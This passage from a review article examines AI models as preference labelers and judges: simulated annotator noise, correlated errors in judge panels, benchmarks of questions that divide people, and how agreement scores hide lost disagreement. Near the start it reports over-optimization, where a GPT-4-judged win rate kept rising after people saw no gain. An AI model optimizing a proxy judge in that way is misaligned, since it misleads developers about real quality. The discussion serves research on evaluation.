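| 13 simulated annotators, with random flips | 0.43 | Yes |

With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, picking the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than reinforcement learning. This strongly contradicted the results with human labels. GPT-4 also judged the win rate in that test, so the rising win rate showed only that GPT-4 rated the answers higher. A developer who relied on that win rate could have kept optimizing long after people stopped seeing any improvement.

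Most of the over-optimization came from the random flips. They caused it even with a single GPT-4 prompt, while the 13 annotators without flips did not cause it at all. AlpacaFarm used a flip rate of 25 percent because it was the lowest rate tested that caused over-optimization. The experiment therefore shows that unrealistically consistent labels can hide over-optimization, but not that the pool reproduced people's differences of opinion.

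The noisy pool's labels were also poor for training an assistant that people would use. Crowdworkers preferred the starting model's answers to Davinci003's 44 percent of the time. That rate was 43 percent after training on the noisy pool's labels, 50 percent after training on the single GPT-4 prompt's labels, and 55 percent after training on human labels. The human labels varied far more than GPT-4's and still produced the best assistant, so their variation was probably not all noise. But the same group of crowdworkers provided the human labels and judged the results, which would favor an assistant trained on their tastes.

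### Random flips don't show what people dispute

Suppose a share p of a pool's labels favor answer A. Reversing a random quarter of all labels changes that share to

0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

| Share for A before flips | Share for A after flips | Reward gap before | Reward gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | no finite value | 1.10 |
| 90% | 70% | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
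| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

If a single AI labeler always picks A, the flips produce a 75/25 split whether people are unanimous or divided 51/49. Like the clamping in Constitutional AI, the flips stop the reward gap from growing without limit but add no information about which pairs people disagree on.

They also make real disagreement harder to see, because they raise the variance of the votes on a unanimous pair from 0 to 0.19, while an evenly split pair stays at 0.25. Someone who knows the flip rate can work back to the original vote share, but estimating a 70 percent share as precisely as without flips takes about 4.6 times as many labels.

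### Do AI models disagree where people do?

Differences between models could be more informative than random noise, because models may disagree more on some items than on others. In AlpacaFarm, most of the variation between simulated annotators came from which model they used, but average variance can't show whether those models disagreed on the same pairs that people did.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this on texts from 14 political science studies. For each study, 13 models and the three researchers labeled the same 100 texts, for example by deciding whether a passage was about gun control. The models and researchers all used the same written instructions, and the researchers did not discuss difficult cases.

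They measured disagreement among the models as 2p(1 − p), which is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed most, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the coders were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where they disagreed. In the other seven, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. Two dissenters among 13 models would give a value of roughly 0.250. Since three coders can split only 2 to 1, the study can't show how closely the models' proportions match those of a larger population.

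Much of this shared disagreement seems to come from unclear instructions. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for one study, agreement among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders. The coders were doctoral students at Harvard, so the study is better evidence about ambiguous texts than about conflicts of values between social groups. In a follow-up with 165 American crowdworkers, the crowdworkers also disagreed more on the texts that most divided the models.

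The result seems to conflict with Dsouza and Kovatchev's finding that small models and students disagreed on mostly different items. Their task was judging chatbot answers, so model size or the type of task could explain the difference.

Weak models can create disagreement where the rules are clear. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, with Claude Opus 4.6 at finding harmful content. In 93 percent of their disagreements, Nano flagged a conversation that Opus did not. Nano often matched harmful keywords but ignored the exceptions that followed them in the rules, for example by treating discussion of stereotypes as hate speech. Nakamura and colleagues recommend excluding models that agree with people much less than people agree with each other.

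A single model's choices also vary between runs. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), different models applying the same principle favored the same answer 72 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for repeated runs of one model. Only the difference, about 8 points, clearly comes from models interpreting the principle differently.

AI models also disagree on safety labels. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, had five models label chatbot answers about drugs, weapons and banned substances. Each pair of models gave conflicting labels on 10 to 20 percent of the answers, even when both came from the same developer. This rate doesn't show whether the conflicts came from mistakes, ambiguous rules or different values, or whether people would disagree about the same answers.

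### Shared errors in panels of AI judges

Developers also combine several AI judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out, but this works poorly if the judges make the same mistakes. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers on ChaosNLI, counting any label that differed from the human majority label as an error. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. Choosing models from different developers helped little, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet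 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A majority label is a poor standard for disputed items, because siding with a 49 percent minority counts as an error. Kohli therefore also compared the panel's votes with the full human split. The average distance between them (half the sum of the absolute differences) was 0.19 on the third of items that divided people least and 0.35 on the third that divided them most. Some of that rise is due to chance, since nine randomly chosen people would typically be off by about 0.14 on an item with an even two-way split. The panel's entropy correlated with human entropy at only 0.30, so its disagreement only weakly predicted which items divide people.

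Adding more models barely helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared a panel of 32 models with random samples of people. Across the three ChaosNLI tasks, the panel's votes estimated the human split about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 people would. They project that an unlimited number of similar models would do no better than four people. At the pay rate in ChaosNLI, four human labels cost about 20 cents.

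Even these low figures may overstate the panel's value. On items that split people 70/30, a single labeler that always chose the majority answer would be worth 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 people, by the same measure, even though its labels would give no sign that people disagreed.

The same researchers found that a panel can be varied without being representative. The panels looked as diverse as 4.2 to 6.5 people when the researchers measured only how much the models' deviations from the human split differed from one another. Models can deviate in many directions while their average remains far from the human split.

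More capable judges are not necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested several panels on RewardBench, where each item has a designated better answer.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
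| 6 frontier and 5 small open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three frontier models from different companies made few mistakes, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding small models made the panel more independent, partly because weaker models make different mistakes. That doesn't mean the small models represent different human viewpoints. The mixed panel's majority vote was also slightly less accurate than the frontier models' (91.5 percent versus 93.3 percent).

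Some developers keep only the training examples on which most AI judges agree. Hossain and colleagues warn that mistakes the judges share can pass this filter and enter the training data. The filter may also keep a pair that divides people if every judge favors the same answer, and the matching votes then make it look as if people agree.

### What a panel can flag and what it may lack

Disagreement among capable models is still useful for finding unclear rules. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave models requests in which two values conflicted, such as a request for an exciting story about 14-year-old shoplifters without a moral lesson. Three AI judges then checked five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's published rules. All five failed the check in 9.7 percent of the cases where the models disagreed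 most, compared with 0.7 percent where they disagreed least. Many of the failures exposed contradictions or ambiguities in the rules. The judges also disagreed about what the rules meant, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42.

Agreement among models is weaker evidence that people agree. On 51 of Kohli's 1,000 items, none of the nine models chose the label that most people had chosen. Of those 51 items, 36 were in the third of items that people disagreed on most. Counting the panel's votes differently could not recover the label most people chose, because no model had voted for it.

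A panel could miss the views of particular groups in the same way. In the DICES safety ratings, Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups considered unsafe some conversations that the overall majority rated safe. In one conversation, a user claimed the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded warmly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. If every model in a panel judged such replies as the older raters did, their ratings would show no disagreement.

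People therefore need to check some of the items on which models agree. Nakamura and colleagues propose having people review a random sample of texts, then using the results to correct the models' count of ambiguous texts. If the models flag 10 percent of texts in both the sample and the full collection, but reviewers find 15 percent of the sample ambiguous, the corrected estimate for the collection is 15 percent. This improves the estimate but doesn't identify the ambiguous texts that the models missed outside the sample.

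## AI judges on questions that divide people

A single AI labeler can show that people disagree by calling a tie or by estimating what share of people would choose each answer. Calling a tie is a judgment about the answers, while estimating shares is a prediction about people, and a model can be poor at one and better at the other. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested models' judgments on questions chosen because people disagree about them. Ni and colleagues tested models' predictions.

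### The No-Consensus Benchmark

Radharapu and colleagues work at Meta. Their benchmark has about 900 questions from ten datasets, each with two defensible answers.

| Why people disagree | Datasets (number of questions) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Scruples Anecdotes (100), MoCa moral stories (43) | Was someone wrong not to like a Valentine's gift? |
| Unclear causes | MoCa causal stories (78) | Did a father who was late for school pickup cause his son's injury in a neighbor's car? |
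| Ambiguous inferences | αNLI (100) | Which of two events better explains how a story ended? |
| Personal taste | Written for the benchmark (100) | Is live music more enjoyable than recorded music? |
| Unsolved questions | Known Unknowns (84) | Are there parallel universes? |
| Public controversies | ProCon (100), ConflictingQA (100) | Were Adam and Eve real historical figures? |
| Social norms | Social Chemistry (100), NormAd (100) | Is it rude to bite your nails in public? |

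Where the researchers had counts of people's answers, they generally kept a question only if at most 70 percent of raters had chosen the same answer. This cut-off works well for the αNLI items, which come from ChaosNLI and have 100 labels each. The MoCa stories have only 25 raters each, so a story on which the public splits 80/20 would still pass about one time in nine.

Six of the ten datasets don't record how people answered, so for most of these six the researchers relied on the type of question. They concede that people may disagree about whether a question such as the one about Adam and Eve lacks a settled answer.

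### Four roles for the same model

Radharapu and colleagues tested five models, all from 2024 or earlier, in four roles:

- As an answerer, the model reasoned about the question and could side with either answer or call the question debatable.
- As a pairwise judge, it read two short answers that argued for opposite sides, then picked the better one or called a tie.
- As a pointwise judge, it scored each of those answers separately, and equal scores counted as neutral.
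- In a debate, two copies of the model argued for three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or called a tie.

Another copy of the same model wrote the answers for the judges. The researchers limited these answers to 100 words and had another copy check that each defended its side without conceding. The judges used a common prompt covering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth. The table shows how often each model was neutral, averaged over the ten datasets.

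| Model | Answerer | Pairwise judge | Pointwise judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61% | 6% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 11% | 33% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 0.3% | 38% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 0.4% | 29% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 13% | 33% | 38% |

Every model was far less neutral when comparing two answers than when answering the question itself. Asked whether people should become vegetarian, GPT-4o gave arguments on both sides and concluded that it was a personal decision. When it judged pairs of answers, it preferred the case for vegetarianism in all three rounds, partly because that answer cited the American Dietetic Association and the United Nations.

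That verdict may reflect the quality of the writing rather than an opinion about vegetarianism, since a person with no view on the subject might also prefer the better-sourced piece. But if the judge favors the same side whenever a topic comes up, the reward model learns to favor that side too. Radharapu and colleagues found that judges tended to favor "no" on scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary tract infections. In moral dilemmas, judges often favored the option that saved more lives.

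The researchers also cut the answers to a word or two, such as "yes" and "no", so that GPT-4o had no arguments to compare. It called a tie on 99 percent of the questions about taste and 98 percent of the ProCon questions. These ties are weak evidence that GPT-4o recognized a disagreement, because it also gave the short answers very low scores for being unhelpful. On the αNLI items, it still picked a winner 93 percent of the time, although at least 30 percent of people had chosen the other explanation. The αNLI test most resembles ordinary labeling, where the labeler picks a label with no argument attached.

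### Scores and debates

Claude 3.5 Haiku was equally neutral on average as an answerer and as a pointwise judge, but when it judged, its neutrality fell from 85 to 34 percent on questions of taste and rose from 17 to 82 percent on αNLI. All five models were less neutral as pointwise judges than as answerers on taste, controversies and unsolved questions. On αNLI, four were more neutral as judges, while Mistral 7B's neutrality fell from 86 to 32 percent.

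However, equal scores are a poor sign of neutrality. Judges gave most answers high scores, and the winning and losing answers differed by only 1.13 points on average. A judge that gave every answer a 7 or an 8 at random would produce ties half the time. In the vegetarian example, GPT-4o scored one answer 8, 8 and 8 over three rounds and the other 7, 7 and 8, so only the third round counts as neutral.

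In debates, the share of ties depended mostly on which model was the judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku called a tie in 8 to 11 percent of debates, whichever models were arguing, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 62 to 65 percent. Yet Llama 3.1 8B almost never called a tie as a pairwise judge. In the debate prompt, a tie is described as both options being equally correct or incorrect, while the pairwise prompt is about which assistant answered better. The wording may explain much of the difference between the two settings, though the debate transcripts were also longer.

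How often GPT-4o gave neutral answers also depended on the prompt. When the researchers left out the neutral option, the share fell from 85 to 31 percent on ConflictingQA and from 73 to 21 percent on Scruples. The raters in the original datasets had no neutral option either, so their splits come from people who had to pick a side.

### Consistent judges and the human split

Radharapu and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with the human split on the moral, causal and αNLI questions. They counted a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then averaged three rounds. Judges with more consistent verdicts were further from the human split, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence. Pairwise judges were further from the human split than pointwise judges.

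Part of this result follows from how the researchers chose the questions. If people split 60/40, a judge that picks the majority's answer in all three rounds has a divergence of 0.24, and one that picks the minority's answer has 0.40. A judge that always calls a tie has less than 0.01. Since every question in the comparison divides people, a judge could do very well by calling a tie every time without reading the question. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a judge distinguishes divided questions from settled ones. Zhang and colleagues ran an AI judge on both kinds of pair in MultiPref, and it picked a winner about equally often on each.

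Radharapu and colleagues add that neutrality isn't always the right response to disagreement. Countries have different laws on drinking alcohol, for example, and a developer may want a model to follow the local law. In that case the developer wants the AI judge to give a firm verdict.

### Two measures of a forecast

Ni and colleagues told models how the raters had been instructed and asked what share of them would give a particular label, such as "hate speech". Let p be the share of raters who gave the label and q the model's prediction. The researchers used two measures:

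variance correlation = the correlation, across items, between p(1 − p) and q(1 − q)

distributional alignment = the average of |p − q| across items

A high variance correlation means the model predicts more disagreement on the items where people disagree more. Distributional alignment, despite its name, measures error, so lower values are better.

A model can do well on variance correlation and badly on average error, or the other way around. Suppose 40 percent of raters call one post hateful and 50 percent call another hateful. A model that predicts 10 and 20 percent has a perfect variance correlation but misses each share by 30 points. If the true shares are 33 and 40 percent, a model that predicts 40 and 33 percent misses each by only 7 points but ranks the wrong post as more divisive. Predictions of 15 and 40 percent rank the posts correctly but have a larger average error of 9 points.

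### Five tasks and 60 settings

The five tasks came from three collections. In the Gab Hate Corpus, raters decided whether posts from the social network Gab were hate speech. Ni and colleagues made three yes-or-no tasks from GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments, with one task each for positive, negative and ambiguous emotions. HelpSteer2 contains preferences between chatbot answers.

The researchers used only items with at least four raters. For each task they drew a random sample of 1,000 items and a divided sample of 200. Each item in the divided sample had at least two dissenting raters, who made up between a third and a half of the panel.

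At each of five model sizes (8, 14, 32, 70 and 671 billion parameters), the researchers compared an ordinary preference-tuned model that answered directly, the same model writing out its reasoning first, and a DeepSeek-R1 model that reasons at length. DeepSeek trained R1 using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. It made the smaller R1 models by training existing models to imitate R1's output, so the comparisons at those sizes test that kind of reinforcement learning only indirectly.

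The 60 settings covered every combination of five model sizes, three kinds of reasoning, two choices about examples (five solved examples or none) and two kinds of forecast (a stated percentage or one drawn from ten repeated answers).

### Stated percentages and repeated answers

Stated percentages matched human disagreement much better than repeated answers did. They had the higher variance correlation in 95 percent of matched comparisons on the random samples, and the lower error in 98 percent on the divided samples. Ni and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer directly and without examples. On divided items, the share they counted from its repeated answers was off from the human share by 45 to 50 points, while its stated percentages were off by 23 to 31 points.

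The two methods also used different questions. The prompt for repeated answers requested the label most raters would choose, so a model that could reliably identify that label would give it every time, however divided people were. Repeated answers were better for predicting the majority label. The practical lesson still holds, because developers who run an AI labeler several times usually ask it for the best label too.

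### Reasoning and divided items

The table shows the average error on divided items, in percentage points, when AI judges stated percentages without seeing solved examples. The last column is for ModernBERT, a model with under half a billion parameters that the researchers trained on human splits.

| Task | Direct answer | Written reasoning | R1 family | Small model trained on human splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
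| Hate speech | 23 | 21 | 22 | 25 |
| Positive emotion | 29 | 24 | 26 | 15 |
| Negative emotion | 28 | 22 | 26 | 15 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 22 | 19 | 25 | 14 |
| Better chatbot answer | 27 | 20 | 24 | 9 |

Written reasoning helped the ordinary models on every task. The R1 models did worse than ordinary models that wrote out their reasoning, though on four tasks they did better than ordinary models that answered directly. In matched comparisons on divided items, an R1 model beat its ordinary counterpart both with and without written reasoning only 18 percent of the time. Forcing the R1 models to reason longer did not reliably help.

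These errors are all large. The minority share on divided items is at least a third, so always answering "50 percent" would miss by at most 17 points, and every average for large language models in the table is worse than that. As on the No-Consensus Benchmark, a sample with only divided items rewards hedging. The R1 models did worse there because they predicted more lopsided splits.

Raters often agree on the random samples, so lopsided predictions are more often right there. The R1 models matched or beat both versions of their counterparts on average error in 62 percent of comparisons on these samples. Without solved examples, they also had the highest average variance correlation on three of the five tasks, but the lowest on chatbot answers. Ni and colleagues' warning about reasoning models therefore has the most support for items that people are known to dispute. The results don't show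 that these models are generally worse at finding such items.

The researchers read 40 hate-speech items on which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, disagreed strongly, to see why their predictions differed. R1's answers tended to apply the written guidelines as if every rater would apply them the same way. V3's answers more often covered how people from different backgrounds might react. In one case, R1 did not count "the left" as a protected group, while V3's answer included the possibility that people on the left might find the post offensive. V3's approach also had faults, since capital letters and exclamation marks affected its predictions. No rater considered the post "DEFEND EUROPA" hate speech, but an ordinary model predicted that 60 percent would, compared with 30 percent for its R1 counterpart.

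### Small models trained on human labels

Ni and colleagues trained ModernBERT and a similar small model, DeBERTa, on 1,250 to 2,000 items per task, with several labels for each item. On the random samples, DeBERTa had a higher variance correlation than any of the large models, which have up to hundreds of billions of parameters, on all three emotion tasks and on hate speech, where it scored 0.55 and the best large model scored 0.46.

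On chatbot preferences, by contrast, the small models' variance correlations were 0.003 and 0.02, so they had learned almost nothing about which pairs divide raters. ModernBERT's error on divided pairs was only 9 points, probably because it predicted a nearly even split for most pairs. The best large model, DeepSeek-V3 with written reasoning, reached a correlation of 0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in disagreement.

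Some of the shortfall in the models' scores comes from the human labels, because small panels measure the public's split imprecisely. The scores are therefore more reliable for comparing models than for judging how well any one model predicts disagreement.

Larger models improved more consistently at predicting the majority label than at predicting the split on divided items. Including solved examples in the prompt helped on hate speech but increased the error on chatbot preferences in every comparison, so a prompt that works for one kind of label may not work for another.

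### Emotion labels in 2026

In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (April 2026), Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues tested some newer models on emotions. They ran GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B 40 times on each of 2,000 GoEmotions comments, using all 28 of the dataset's labels, including "neutral", and counted the emotions in the responses. A second dataset of emotion ratings brought the total to 640,000 responses.

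The models' average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human labels was between 0.45 and 0.59, compared with 0.30 for RoBERTa, a small model trained on GoEmotions. Their entropy correlated with the raters' entropy at 0.20 to 0.24, and RoBERTa's at 0.47. RoBERTa had an advantage because it was trained on the same collection of comments, possibly including some of the test comments.

A large divergence doesn't always mean that a model missed a disagreement. On comments where every rater chose the same emotion, the four models still had divergences of 0.31 to 0.56. Three reported disapproval much more often than people did. The models came closest to people on emotions with obvious vocabulary, such as gratitude and love, and were furthest from them on emotions such as approval and realization, where the reader has to infer what the writer meant.

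Making the output more random reduced the divergence for all four models. But GPT-5.4-mini's correlation with human entropy stayed at about 0.21, so its extra variation matched the comments that divided people no better than before. Inoshita and colleagues also adjusted the models' label frequencies using human data. The best adjustment lowered the divergence by 12 to 14 percent for three models and hardly at all for Qwen3-8B, which already had the lowest divergence. Qwen3-8B's divergence was low mainly because it gave cautious answers, and it tracked disagreement no better than the others.

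This study supports Ni and colleagues on the value of human training data and the weakness of repeated answers. It doesn't test whether the newer models could forecast a split, because the researchers never asked them to. The study also used no solved examples or written reasoning.

### Uncertainty about judges' philosophies

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favorable result with newer models. Three annotators with legal training read 220 opinions by US Supreme Court justices and answered 14 questions about each, such as whether the justice interpreted the law by its text or by its purpose. For each question, they chose one of two opposing views or "Unknown/Hard to Say". They agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47.

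Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered the same questions. Every model chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often when the three annotators had split two to one than when they were unanimous, and most often when all three had given different answers. The models agreed with people least on the kinds of question people found hardest, such as whether an opinion favored treating everyone the same or correcting for disadvantage.

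The answer options make this result harder to interpret. With only three, the annotators can all differ only if one chose "Unknown/Hard to Say", and some of the two-to-one splits must also involve that option. A model may have chosen it because the opinion contained little evidence about the justice's view, as one annotator had also noticed. That lack of evidence is useful to know about, but noticing it isn't the same as recognizing that some readers see a commitment to the text where others see a commitment to purpose.

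Models were also often more hesitant than the annotators to choose a side. For seven of the ten, the most common mismatch was a model choosing "Unknown/Hard to Say" when an annotator had chosen a side. For the other three, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, it was choosing the opposite side. The legal study used one model at a time, but its result fits Nakamura and colleagues' finding that panels of models disagree more on texts that divide people.

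### Other tests of reasoning and judging

*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) is partly at odds with Ni and colleagues. It reports that reasoning generally brought models closer to human label distributions, though not on every measure. But how the models ranked the less popular answers depended mostly on what they had learned before reasoning. Reasoning may therefore improve a model's choice of the leading answer without much improving its estimate of how dissenters would answer.

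The length of a model's reasoning may indicate where people disagree. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), people and models judged how likely various conclusions were. Gemini 3 wrote longer reasoning on items where people's judgments were more spread out, with a correlation of 0.50. A developer could use unusually long reasoning to select items for human review, even when the final answer shows no doubt. The combined answers of all the models matched people's judgments better than single models' answers did, but not as well as groups of people matched each other.

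Reasoning could also make models' judgments more alike. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared quick and reasoned answers from five leading models. Overall agreement between the models hardly changed with reasoning. On the 21 scenarios that most divided them, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, rose from 0.08 to 0.23, but this increase was not statistically conclusive. If it holds up, a panel of reasoning models would disagree less on the cases where its disagreement is most informative.

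How closely AI judges agree with people also depends on the criterion. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five AI judges and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. On the quality of the answers, which raters could largely verify, the judges agreed with people 88 percent as much as people agreed with each other. On two more subjective criteria, the figures were 58 and 66 percent. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that AI judges can appear to outperform people on contested items because of how researchers select the items or which human ratings they use for comparison.

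### How far the results conflict

Radharapu and colleagues found that judges rarely call a tie when they compare two arguments, while Zheng and colleagues found that models hesitate more where people disagree. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a model can have some information about disagreement and still pick a winner when the prompt asks for the better answer. The models are also about two years apart. None of the later studies described here repeats Meta's comparison between answering and judging, so judges in late 2026 may not call ties as rarely as the Llama models did.

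The legal result is also consistent with the weak correlations in the emotion study. Suppose 30 percent of questions divide people, and a model answers "hard to say" on 20 percent of those questions and 10 percent of the others. A chart would clearly show that the model gives this answer twice as often where people disagree, but the correlation between the answer and human disagreement would be only about 0.14. People would agree on more than half of the questions the model answered this way, and the model would give a definite answer to 80 percent of the questions that divide people.

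## How agreement scores can hide lost disagreement

Before researchers use an AI judge at scale, they usually have people label a sample of the same items and measure how often the judge agrees with them. If the judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, they accept it as a substitute for a human rater. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with six annotators 86.7 percent of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed 88.9 percent of the time. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses a similar comparison with five experts to justify scoring a whole benchmark with AI judges. This check catches bad judges, but on items that divide people, a judge can raise its score by never giving the minority's answer.

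### The arithmetic of a 70/30 item

Suppose 70 percent of people prefer answer A and 30 percent prefer B. Two raters picked at random agree 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A judge that always picks A agrees with a random rater 70 percent of the time. A judge that reproduces the split by picking A 70 percent of the time agrees with a random rater only 58 percent of the time. Against the majority label, the first judge scores 100 percent and the second scores 70 percent.

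More generally, if a share p of raters choose A and the judge chooses A with probability q, their expected agreement is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

With p at 0.7 this equals 0.3 + 0.4q, so every step toward always answering A raises the score.

| How people split | Random rater and another rater, or a judge that reproduces the split | Random rater and a judge that always picks the majority's answer |
|---|---|---|
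| 50/50 | 50% | 50% |
| 60/40 | 52% | 60% |
| 70/30 | 58% | 70% |
| 75/25 | 62.5% | 75% |
| 90/10 | 82% | 90% |
| 100/0 | 100% | 100% |

The majority-picking judge gains most on items that split 75/25.

Agreement scores can hide lost disagreement even when they correct for chance. If half the items in a dataset split 70/30 for A and half split 70/30 for B, kappa is 0.16 between two raters and 0.40 between a rater and a judge that always sides with the majority. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a judge decided whether models had given in to pressure to change their answers. On 30 items, its kappa with people was between 0.405 and 0.469, slightly above the 0.395 between two people. The paper attributes most of the error to ambiguous labels rather than the judge. That may be right, but a judge that always chose the more common reading of a borderline case could produce the same figures.

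Other scores don't have this problem. If the judge outputs a probability for A, researchers can penalize it by the squared difference between that probability and each rater's vote, counting A as 1 and B as 0. On the 70/30 item, the average penalty is 0.21 for a judge that outputs 0.7 and 0.30 for one that outputs 1.

### GPT-4 and the majority in UltraFeedback

GPT-4 scored four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts for the public dataset UltraFeedback, producing about 340,000 preference pairs. In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of three students on 400 pairs of answers. Each student labeled each pair a win, a loss or a tie, so random guessing would give 33 percent agreement.

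GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7 percent of the time, and the students agreed with each other about 56 percent of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority vote more often, 68.6 percent of the time. Cui and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 "better reflects the collective human preferences".

Part of the rise comes from comparing the judge with a majority vote instead of one rater, because a majority vote removes the dissenting votes that the judge could fail to match. On a two-way item that splits 70/30, a judge that always picks the popular answer goes from 70 percent agreement with one rater to 78 percent with the majority of three. A judge that picks each answer as often as the raters do goes from 58 to 61 percent. The UltraFeedback figures are good evidence that GPT-4 often gave the popular answer, but they don't show whether it could identify the pairs that divided the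 students. AlpacaFarm's single GPT-4 labeler also matched a crowd majority about as often as another crowdworker did, although its labels varied far less.

Cui and colleagues then compared GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet with the students' majority votes in more detail. They first dropped every pair on which the three students had given three different verdicts, which removed the most disputed cases and left 266 pairs. On one of the three test sets, the students' majority called a tie 17.6 percent of the time, GPT-4 8.8 percent and Claude 1.4 percent.

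### Giving people the same target

Researchers often compare how well a judge agrees with the majority label with how well people agree with one another. This favors the judge, because individual votes are harder to match than a merged label. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* makes the comparison fairer by scoring each person against the median rating of the others.

One of its datasets contains commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe changes to code. Six people rated how well each message explained the reason for a change, and they disagreed noticeably on half of the 400 messages. On that half, GPT-4's agreement with the merged rating was 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. When the researchers instead compared each rater with the median of the others, the human figure rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically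 significant.

Scoring only disputed items also gives an outside judge a misleading advantage over the raters. An item counts as disputed because its raters happened to disagree, which guarantees them a low agreement score, while the judge's rating played no part in the selection. On disputed summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo scored 0.43 higher than the raters. When the researchers put a human rater in the judge's place and used the other raters to select the disputed items, that human also scored higher, by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python.

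Over all items, the best judges from the original studies scored below the human baseline, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better. The fairer comparison corrects an inflated view of AI judges, but it still scores everyone against a merged rating. If people split 70/30 on an item, a judge that always picks the majority's answer would beat the average person on this measure too.

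### When one rater accepts several answers

Using vote counts also means assuming that each rater has a single answer in mind. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study rating indeterminacy, where one person may consider several ratings of an item correct. This happens when the item lacks context or the instructions leave a word such as "toxic" partly undefined.

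Most rating tasks use forced choice, so when a rater could defend both "toxic" and "not toxic", the dataset records only one. Guerdan and colleagues propose collecting response sets instead, in which raters mark every rating they find reasonable. The table shows why this matters for two comments, assuming that people who accept both ratings pick each one half the time when forced to choose.

| Raters who | Comment 1 | Comment 2 |
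|---|---|---|
| Accept only "toxic" | 35% | 20% |
| Accept only "not toxic" | 65% | 50% |
| Accept both | 0% | 30% |
| Pick "toxic" under forced choice | 35% | 35% |
| Accept "toxic" in a response set | 35% | 50% |

A website might remove comments that at least half of raters would accept labeling as toxic. It would remove only the second comment, although the forced-choice votes are the same for both. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal which answers each rater finds reasonable unless the options cover every case, for example with a "maybe" that raters must use when both answers are reasonable. A judge that reproduces the forced-choice split exactly can therefore still be wrong about what people would accept.

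Their preferred measure compares the share of human raters who accept each rating with the judge's share, and adds up the squared differences. For the second comment, the human shares are 0.5 for "toxic" and 0.8 for "not toxic", which sum to more than 1 because some raters accept both. A judge with shares of 0.35 and 0.65 has an error of 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045, even though its forced-choice split could match the human split exactly.

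### How much worse the standard choice can be

Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They ran each model ten times per item with both question formats. They then took the top-ranked judge under each measure of agreement and tested it on two practical jobs, filtering content and estimating how common a property is.

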